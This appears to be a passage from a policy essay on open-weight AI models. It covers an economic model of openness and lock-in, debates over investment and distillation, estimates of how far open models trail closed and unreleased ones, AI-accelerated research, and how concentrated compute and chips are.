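In the second period, what happened in the first affects the cost of adapting each model. If the deployer stays with the incumbent, its experience with that model helps, and its costs fall by a factor of 1 + kQ₁. The number k measures how much it learns from each unit of use. If it switches to the entrant, that experience is worthless, but it can reuse whatever the incumbent made public, and its costs fall by a factor of 1 + η₁. Both developers choose maximum openness in the second period because there is no later competition to worry about. The entrant charges the low fee and the incumbent has to match it. The deployer therefore stays if

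kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

This is how learning creates lock-in without any contract or penalty for leaving. A company that has spent a year finding out how one model fails, and has built its tests around those failures, would have to start again with another. Openness works in both directions. It encourages use, which builds loyalty, but it also makes leaving easier. Substituting the formula for Q₁ gives the most openness that the incumbent can offer without losing its customer:

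η₁ = k(θ − w₁)/(2c − k(θ − w₁)).

The incumbent can charge a high or a low fee in the first period, and only three combinations of fee and openness are worth considering. In what Xu and colleagues call Harvest, it charges the high fee with full openness, earns what it can now and lets the customer leave. In Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the customer. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, which encourages so much use and learning that it can be more open and still keep the customer.

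In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, c is 1, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5. The incumbent then chooses Harvest when k is at most 0.192, Defend when k is above that and up to 0.237, and Dominate when k is between 0.237 and about 0.267, where the analysis stops. The table shows one case of each. Welfare is the sum of all three companies' profits and the users' benefit, and the last column shows what welfare would be if a law required full openness.

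| k | Strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period use | Second-period supplier | Welfare | Welfare under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Entrant | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Incumbent | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | Incumbent | 158.7 | 154.2 |

When k is 0.26, the incumbent would earn 7.81 from Harvest, 8.80 from Defend and 9.49 from Dominate, so it chooses Dominate. It accepts a low fee now because a loyal customer will pay again later. If the law requires full openness, the incumbent cannot keep the customer. Even at the low fee, first-period use would be 5.63, and 0.26 times that is 1.46, just short of the 1.5 it would need. A low fee no longer secures later business, so the incumbent raises it to 2.5. First-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, although the model is now more open, and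 welfare in that period falls by 13.0. Second-period welfare rises by 8.4 because the entrant's model has become easier to adapt, so the law causes a net loss of 4.6, or about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

In this illustration, the law reduces welfare only in a narrow range of k, above about 0.257. When k is 0.20, the law nearly triples welfare. Nobody has measured k for real companies, so a legislator can't tell from these numbers which case applies.

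The result also depends on assumptions that favor the incumbent. One is that the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model is useless with any other model. If some of it carries over, the trap can disappear. Another is that public information helps people adapt the entrant's model as much as the incumbent's. If it is at most two-thirds as useful for the entrant's model, the trap disappears in the illustrated case. The analysis also assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable, that no one spends money on research, that the deployer considers only its current profit, and that the entrant is sure to appear. When Xu and colleagues instead make the entrant pay to enter, and the entry cost is moderate, the incumbent may restrict openness just enough to keep the entrant out and then charge a monopoly price. In their illustration, a law requiring openness breaks this monopoly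 and raises welfare, as advocates of open weights would expect.

Another assumption, which matters even more for open weights, is that the incumbent alone sets the price of using its model, even when the model is fully open. But once the weights are public, cloud companies can host the model too. If competition among them held the first-period fee at 0.5 in the last row of the table, the same formulas would give welfare of 168.8 under the law, more than with Dominate. The trap therefore requires a developer that can open its model and still control the price. Thresholds like the one in Meta's license would help a developer keep that control by limiting how large its competitors could grow without permission.

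Xu and colleagues also consider a company that develops and deploys its own model and cannot use any other. It chooses full openness because it has no customers to lose. Meta was close to this position in the Llama years, when it mainly used its models in its own applications. It now has customers who could leave. However, Xu and colleagues warn against inferring a company's strategy from its behavior, because differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern.

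### Ball's argument about investment

Even if some companies always want to release weights, doing so might make it unprofitable for anyone to develop better models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, made this argument on X on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" and concluded that they "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending on things such as data centers (quoted in cloudmagazin, 2026).

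Ball had written in June, while criticizing government delays to new models, that laboratories have only a few months after a release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. The developer needs five months to break even. If the free model arrives after eight months, the developer makes $1.2 billion, but if it arrives after four, the developer loses $400 million. Investors who expect the second outcome won't fund the next model.

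In Ball's view, the state would eventually have to pay instead. He predicted "full AI communism", with governments supplying AI as a kind of public infrastructure, and The AI Daily Brief reports that he considered this dystopian. If he is right, the anti-monopoly argument fails on its own terms, because open weights would weaken the large companies but leave the state as the only organization able to develop advanced AI.

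Distillation makes the problem worse because, to the extent that open models depend on copying closed ones, they can't keep improving unless somebody keeps paying for the closed ones. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's model Fable on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

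Stout replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. Linux is a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, yet it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing. Companies made their money from other things, such as applications and data. Stout also denies that the state must supply any good that anyone can use for free, since open-source software is the standard example of such a good supplied by private organizations. And he thinks Ball contradicts himself. Stout argues that customers will pay for the most advanced models if they still value them, and that if they don't, the lead isn't worth its price.

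The last of these replies overlooks that a frontier model might be valuable and still unprofitable. A new medicine can be worth far more to patients than it cost to develop, yet bankrupt its developer if competitors can copy it at once. Whether AI developers recover their costs depends on how quickly open models catch up and how much customers will pay for a small lead. Stout argues more convincingly that laboratories could protect their lead without a ban on open weights by detecting distillation themselves. They can see how accounts are created, who pays for them and what their users ask.

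The comparison with Linux is also only partly reassuring. Companies that sold complementary products paid many Linux programmers, and Nvidia or the cloud companies might similarly pay for open models. But few companies could afford to do that at the frontier, and those that could would probably fund models that increased demand for their own products. That would avoid Ball's state monopoly, but a few large businesses would control the next generation of models.

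Others have accused Chinese laboratories of dumping, which means selling below cost to damage a foreign industry. Stout finds this implausible because a company that does it must raise prices later to recover its losses, and nobody can charge for weights that are already free. But a developer could keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and charge for that one instead. Whether this would be profitable depends on how many customers would rather wait for someone else's open model.

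Events so far don't support Ball's prediction. In the three months after K3 came out, Meta launched Muse Wonder, and Reflection and Mistral announced new models. But companies had committed most of the money for these models before July, so they are weak evidence of what investors will do in a few years. Some people would welcome a slowdown, including the employees who asked the American government in July to support ways of pacing AI development.

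One compromise would be to delay open releases. Building Our Future's *Build an American Third-Path for AI* recommends that American developers combine commercial licenses with staged release of weights. Meta took much the same approach with Muse Spark Open. It sold the model for ten weeks before releasing the weights and can still charge large users. This protects some of the income that Ball worries about, but also some of the market power that open weights are supposed to remove.

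### Motives and the first premise

Meta's releases are very weak evidence about whether concentration is dangerous, because Meta gave up little to make them and became more selective once it had models to sell. If it had given up a large income to release Llama, that would have been a sign that its leaders took the danger very seriously. Meta's commercial interests don't make Zuckerberg's argument false, any more than Ball's job at OpenAI makes his false.

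A company's commercial interests help predict whether it will keep releasing weights. If releases are profitable, the company will continue them without anyone having to persuade its shareholders. But openness tends to be least profitable for the company with the best model, which can charge a premium for it. Companies that are behind have more reason to release weights, because they have less revenue to lose and a free model can win them users and hurt the leader.

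The premise doesn't depend on any particular company. While Meta kept its new models closed between April and August 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Releases can continue as long as several developers are behind the leader, have enough money to stay fairly close and expect to gain from openness. That could be enough to preserve competition or give customers a backup. It does less to support Zuckerberg's hope that many holders of advanced AI will restrain one another, because these incentives keep the strongest models closed. Zuckerberg can fairly say that Meta isn't keeping Muse Wonder to itself, since it sells access, but customers can use the model only as long as Meta lets them.

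## How far open models trail closed and unreleased ones

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their strongest models closed, so the anti-monopoly argument depends on how closely open-weight models follow. Researchers usually express the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Recent estimates for general ability range from about three to ten months, and the longest come from tests with private questions. All of these estimates exclude models that companies use internally but have not released. Those models matter most to Zuckerberg's hope that many holders of advanced AI will check one another.

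### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when no model was clearly better. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

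The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a lenient test. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag rose to six months.

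Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20. Epoch's best estimate of its score is 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model Google released the previous November. By that comparison, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. But its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so Gemini 3 Pro may not be better.

Mozilla reached a similar figure from different data, estimating in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. It fitted trends to results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, for example, has a horizon of about 12 hours.

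The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 at its launch on July 16, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). That put it third, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 1, according to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four, with the best open model three points behind the leader. The gap on Epoch's index that day was five points, compared with an average of eight earlier in the year.

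Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, did not advance the open frontier. Lambert ranks it above GLM-5.2, a June model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, but below Kimi K3 and Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. It is still the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, and Lambert thinks it roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese ones.

The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 only two weeks before Mozilla took its September measurements. By mid-October neither Z.ai nor Moonshot had released a newer model, while the leading closed models were now Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder. The gap was therefore probably unusually narrow when Mozilla measured it.

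### Different tests, different lags

Several evaluators compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models, and their results vary a good deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, and AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, each ran their own evaluations.

| Evaluator | Ability | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag |
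|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

CAISI's tests put the model almost twice as far behind in general ability as the Artificial Analysis index did. One possible reason is that developers can train, deliberately or not, on material resembling a public benchmark. Epoch notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were about four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the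 private ones. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through an independent host, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, lists a lag of about seven months in judging furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity estimate dates from October and concerns GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Because the two organizations use different tests, the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since.

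Kimi K3 does best at coding. Mozilla reports that K3 debuted in first place in a website-coding contest where developers vote without knowing which model wrote the code. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 88.3 against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed by more on a test of real software-engineering problems, scoring 81.2 against 86.6 for Fable 5. The models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

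Open models do worse than closed ones on professional work and very long documents. On a test in which experts grade knowledge work, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens (fragments of words), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Kimi K3 also needed about 130 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, roughly twice the median, and Taboga found it the slowest of six models compared.

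Open models are close enough to closed ones for many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A software company that needs one of those tasks may not care that a closed model is better at something else. The competition version of the anti-monopoly argument therefore has reasonable support in coding and less in expert knowledge work.

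Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody knows by how much, and Taboga describes its effectiveness and cost as unresolved. A developer can start collecting a closed model's answers for training on the day that model goes on sale, and so skip some of the research that produced them. The distilled model may learn to give the kinds of answer that benchmarks reward without becoming as good as the original at unusual problems, in which case benchmarks would understate the lag. If closed developers learned to block distillation, the lag could lengthen even if open developers were no less skilled. Outsiders can't distill an unreleased model because they can't collect its answers.

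### From months to capability

METR's time horizons make it possible to turn a lag in months into a difference in ability. If the horizon of the best closed models doubles every *d* months and open models trail by *L* months, the closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. Mozilla estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so its 4.4-month lag implies a ratio of

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7.

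When an open model can manage a ten-hour task, the best closed model can manage one of about 17 hours.

Progress has since accelerated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. With the same lag, the ratio becomes

2^(4.4/3.6) ≈ 2.3.

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. An open model 4.4 months behind would manage about 12 hours at the new rate of progress, compared with 15 or 16 if the doubling time were still 5.5 months. The same lag in months therefore produces a larger capability gap when progress speeds up. To keep the best public models' horizons at 1.7 times their own, open developers would have to cut their lag to about 2.9 months.

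The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the ratio between about 2.2 and 2.6. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined, so the faster rate isn't limited to METR's tasks.

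Mozilla's own data is more encouraging for open models, whose horizons doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would have closed a gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months. That extrapolation looks doubtful now that METR's rate for the leading models is faster than either. Catching up also tends to be quicker while there is a leader to learn from, so closing the gap quickly doesn't imply that open models would overtake closed ones.

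A time horizon measured on tidy tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio between open and closed models' horizons might still hold even if the horizons themselves are wrong, but nobody has compared the two on ordinary work.

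### Unreleased models

Epoch can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Outsiders normally can't tell how much this matters, but METR got a rare look inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews.

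METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI's contribution to research.

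The assessment's appendix lists several internal models, and *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives some of their scores. One identified only as Model 4, which Anthropic finished training in September or October, scored 178.6 on the company's index. The public Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Anthropic's index and Epoch's are not interchangeable, but a four-point lead would be substantial on Epoch's, where an average gap of eight points corresponded to a lag of four months.

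Every model is unreleased for a while, so one that finished training in the autumn may just be the next product. Even so, leaving out internal models can hide a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

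Mowshowitz also quotes the AI commentator Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies in general have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't tell how many months ahead those internal models are. If companies stopped releasing their best models, the published lag between open and closed models could shrink even as open models fell further behind the best unreleased ones.

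Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before selling it. If open models trail the ones on sale by 4.4 months, they trail the internal ones by 7.4. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, the company's staff would have a model that could handle tasks about 4.2 times as long as the best open model could.

### How a private lead could grow

A company with a better unreleased model can use it to write code, run experiments and look for improvements to the next model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why even a doubling of the rate of progress implies a great deal of help from AI. In her account, a model's ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of compute. If algorithms used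 to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If they used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling the pace with the same computing power then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the ninefold figure to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She pictures each researcher getting ten days of work done for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

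This could widen a lead. For example, a leader might start four months ahead of a follower and then progress at twice the old rate, while the follower continues as before. After a year, the leader would have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower 12. Including the head start, the follower would now need 16 months to reach the leader's present level. Epoch's method, which measures how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, would give a lag of only eight months. Because published lags are backward-looking, they understate how long catching up will take when the leader is accelerating.

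The follower in this example learns nothing from the leader and gets no faster. Real followers can copy published research, hire the leader's employees and distill its products. They can also use open-weight models in their own research, which is a benefit of releasing weights. If a model that doubled the leader's pace becomes available to everyone a few months later, followers with enough computing power for the experiments may speed up too. The leader would still have an advantage, but it need not grow without limit.

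Anthropic may not be pulling away from anyone. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less for benchmarks than others do. If Anthropic's rivals are accelerating in the same way, several leading developers could pull ahead of open models while staying close to one another.

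Several things could slow a company that uses AI to improve AI. On Cotra's assumptions, another tenfold increase in research labor would only about triple the pace of discovery unless computing power for experiments also grew. Good ideas also become harder to find. Judgment may be another limit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Choosing a research direction is similar because nobody can check the answer automatically.

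Forecasters disagree about how strong these brakes are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. They expect AI to be able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam's data on everyday work at OpenAI and Google suggest a longer wait. METR saw evidence that might help settle the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding the information is a reasonable precaution if it would help those developers, but doing so also keeps them behind.

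### Whether older weights would help

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg says the greatest danger is that laboratories will keep powerful models for themselves, because no outside system could then check those models. He also worries about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself. He argues that a laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind, and that one that succeeds might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. That laboratory could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute.

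His arithmetic is right given his assumptions, and the crucial one is that nobody else becomes more efficient. In that case, a developer with a hundredfold efficiency gain would need only about 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. If the others reached a tenth of the leader's efficiency, the leader would need about 9%, and if they reached half, it would need a third.

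Releasing older weights could help others keep up, because a new open model lets them do more with the hardware they have. How much it helps depends on how fast models are improving. If a self-improving system doubled its efficiency every month, anyone using weights 4.4 months old would be about 21 times less efficient, and the leader could match the rest of the world with less than 5% as much compute. A lag that is tolerable in today's market might be far too long in the situation Zuckerberg fears most. The leader would also still have its unpublished methods and would be using them to build the next model.

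Releasing older weights does even less to reduce secrecy, because a company can publish an old model and say nothing about the one its researchers use. Meta keeps Muse Wonder closed for commercial reasons but sells access to it, so customers at least know roughly what it can do. Outside inspection addresses secrecy more directly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

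Zuckerberg's own remedies for self-improvement rely on a handful of very large companies and the state, and mostly don't involve open weights. He hopes that several laboratories will achieve self-improvement at about the same time. He also wants Meta and others to build enough computing capacity to keep pace, while directing most of it to people's own goals. For new models in general, he proposes giving the government partly trained copies before public release. These proposals could reduce the danger from a single secretive laboratory, but they leave little role for a person with a downloaded model.

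In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that greater openness would probably do good in the short term and make it harder for one group to monopolize advanced AI. But sharing scientific results and source code also reduces the leader's advantage. If competitors are close behind when someone develops very powerful AI, the leader may lose the race by adopting any safety measure that delays or weakens the system. Bostrom was more favorable towards openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which need not make the race closer.

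A developer four months ahead could spend three months making a dangerous model safer and still finish first, but a two-month lead would be too short. Zuckerberg partly accepts this reasoning. He calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", and says that if American laboratories extended their lead by more than a few months, taking longer to deal with new risks might lead to safer results. In his essay, he therefore treats American companies' lead over foreign ones as useful for safety, even though he considers it dangerous for one laboratory to lead everyone else.

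A developer with a lead may use the extra time for safety work or to get further ahead. Bostrom's argument is strongest if the leader is cautious and its closest rival is not, while Zuckerberg's is strongest if the leader can't be trusted with the advantage. People who disagree about open weights often disagree about which of these describes the leading companies, and measuring capabilities can't settle that.

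Both arguments also concern competitors closer to the leader than today's open-weight models are. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Opus 5.5 and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. A company that paused for three months would probably lose its place to another closed developer before an open model caught up. Weights that are several months old therefore add little to the pressure Bostrom describes while the closed developers are so close together. They also do little to restrain a laboratory with a much stronger unreleased model. Publishing the strongest model as soon as it was ready would do more to equalize power, but the leader would give up most of the time it might have spent making its next model safe.

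## The advantage that compute and talent keep

Even if a company published its strongest model the day it finished training, most people who downloaded the weights would still need suitable hardware, software and staff to run it, or the money to pay someone who had them. This is a problem for the premise that recipients can run and adapt the model, especially if they are supposed to restrain a powerful company or government.

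### From a download to a working service

Memory is usually the first obstacle. A computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory while the model runs. Developers can shrink the weights by quantization, which means storing each one less precisely, sometimes at a cost in quality. Half a byte per weight is a common choice. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, so it needs

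2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centers use, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them to hold K3.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 1 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 408 GB | 6 |
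| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for every conversation. Newer chips have more memory, so a model needs fewer of them. A good home computer can run Muse Glimmer, but almost no one can run K3 without access to a data center.

Speed is a separate problem. Lee, Li and Widder explain in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) that a computer has to move billions of weights from memory to the processor for every token it produces, and that this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, which means reading 21 gigabytes. A workstation that can hold the model in memory but read only 100 gigabytes a second would produce at most five tokens a second. A single H100 reads more than 30 times as fast. A busy host can also share much of this reading among many customers'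 requests, while a hospital that asks its own copy a few questions an hour can't, and its chips sit idle between questions.

The hardware also needs software that can load the model. One widely used program is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's first Llama model on ordinary processors. Meta's own code was written for Nvidia graphics cards, and one powerful enough cost about $1,600 or more at the time. Stored at half a byte per weight, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama takes only 3.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory. Gerganov's work let many people use weights that had been impractical for them.

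Agents also need software, often called a harness, that controls what the model can see, remember and do. Mozilla reports that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model. A person who downloads weights doesn't get the harness that a closed provider has built around its own model.

The service then needs someone on duty at all times to keep it running. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each. They need to know how to spread a model across several chips and how to test a new version before customers depend on it.

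Adapting the model is harder still. A common way of fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 45 terabytes for K3, which is 32 times what it takes to run the model. Most small groups instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which takes less memory. These groups still need good examples to train on and people who can tell whether the model has improved.

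### One copy or a thousand

Suppose a research institute has 18 H100s and a large company has 18,000, and both download K3. The institute can run one copy and the company a thousand. If a copy takes a day to search one program for security flaws, the company can search a thousand programs in a day, which would take the institute almost three years.

The company could instead use all its chips on one problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

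1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

On a hard problem, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the institute's single attempt will probably fail. A hundred attempts would succeed 63% of the time, and a thousand more than 99.99%. But if each attempt has a 20% chance, ten attempts succeed 89% of the time and a hundred practically always, so going from a hundred to a thousand adds almost nothing.

Real returns probably diminish faster than this, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to recognize the right answer among a thousand. The company's advantage is therefore greatest on hard problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a way into a computer system. The institute could also make the same thousand attempts one after another with fewer chips, so it loses most when speed matters.

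Diminishing returns may offer less protection in AI research. In Cotra's model, discovery depends on the square roots of research labor and computing power, so a company with a thousand times as much computing power for experiments but the same labor would make discoveries about 32 times as fast. If copies of an AI model could do the researchers' work, the company would have a thousand times as much of both, and discovery would be 1,000 times as fast (√1,000 × √1,000). Current AI models can't replace researchers that completely, and the company would use up the easy ideas sooner. Still, giving both organizations the same AI model would do little to close the gap if they used it mainly for research, because the one with more chips could run more copies.

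### Who has the chips

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts that at roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

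These estimates rely on satellite images, a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support, and assumptions about which chips are inside. But even if Epoch underestimated Horinger by half, Colossus 2 would still be about seven times as large. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, the institute's 18 H100s would cost about $1.4 million and the company's 18,000 about $1.4 billion.

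Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held the record with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. Horinger reached about that size two years later. Epoch expects Horinger to grow by about three quarters by early 2028, while the capacity of the largest site would more than quadruple over the same period if it kept doubling at the same rate.

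Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total supply of AI computing power has grown at a similar pace, about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The largest site's share of the total has therefore probably not changed much. But if the total keeps growing at this rate, a university that buys a cluster and uses it for three years will have its share fall by a factor of about 36.

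Chip production is more concentrated than data centers are. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia earns 80 to 90% of the revenue from AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, partly because of American export controls. Chinese companies develop most of the strongest open-weight models, so the developers who release the most capable weights often have relatively few chips to run them on.

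Moonshot ran into this problem within days of launching Kimi K3. According to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), the company announced on July 19 that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. It stopped accepting new subscribers to keep serving existing ones, and said it would reopen subscriptions in batches as it added capacity. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge, probably because it hadn't expected K3 to be so popular. He added that K3 needs a lot of computing power.

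Taboga concludes from the episode that frontier-class weights alone are not enough to provide a service that can grow with demand. That is true, but the episode is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems. At launch, Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights but had not yet released them, so other companies probably couldn't host the model. Once the weights are public, customers the developer turns away can go to another host, so a shortage at one company matters less if other hosts have spare chips.

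### Why open models stall before production

Developers' reports suggest that chips are only part of the difficulty. In May 2026, SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51% of those who used open models had one in production, meaning in a product or system that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models.

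Multiplying these figures gives a smaller gap. About 40% of all the developers had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one. The production rate for open models may be lower partly because they are easy to try. A free download attracts people who are only curious, and many of their experiments were never going to become products.

Mozilla breaks down the problems that users of open models reported:

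| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialized support | 22% |
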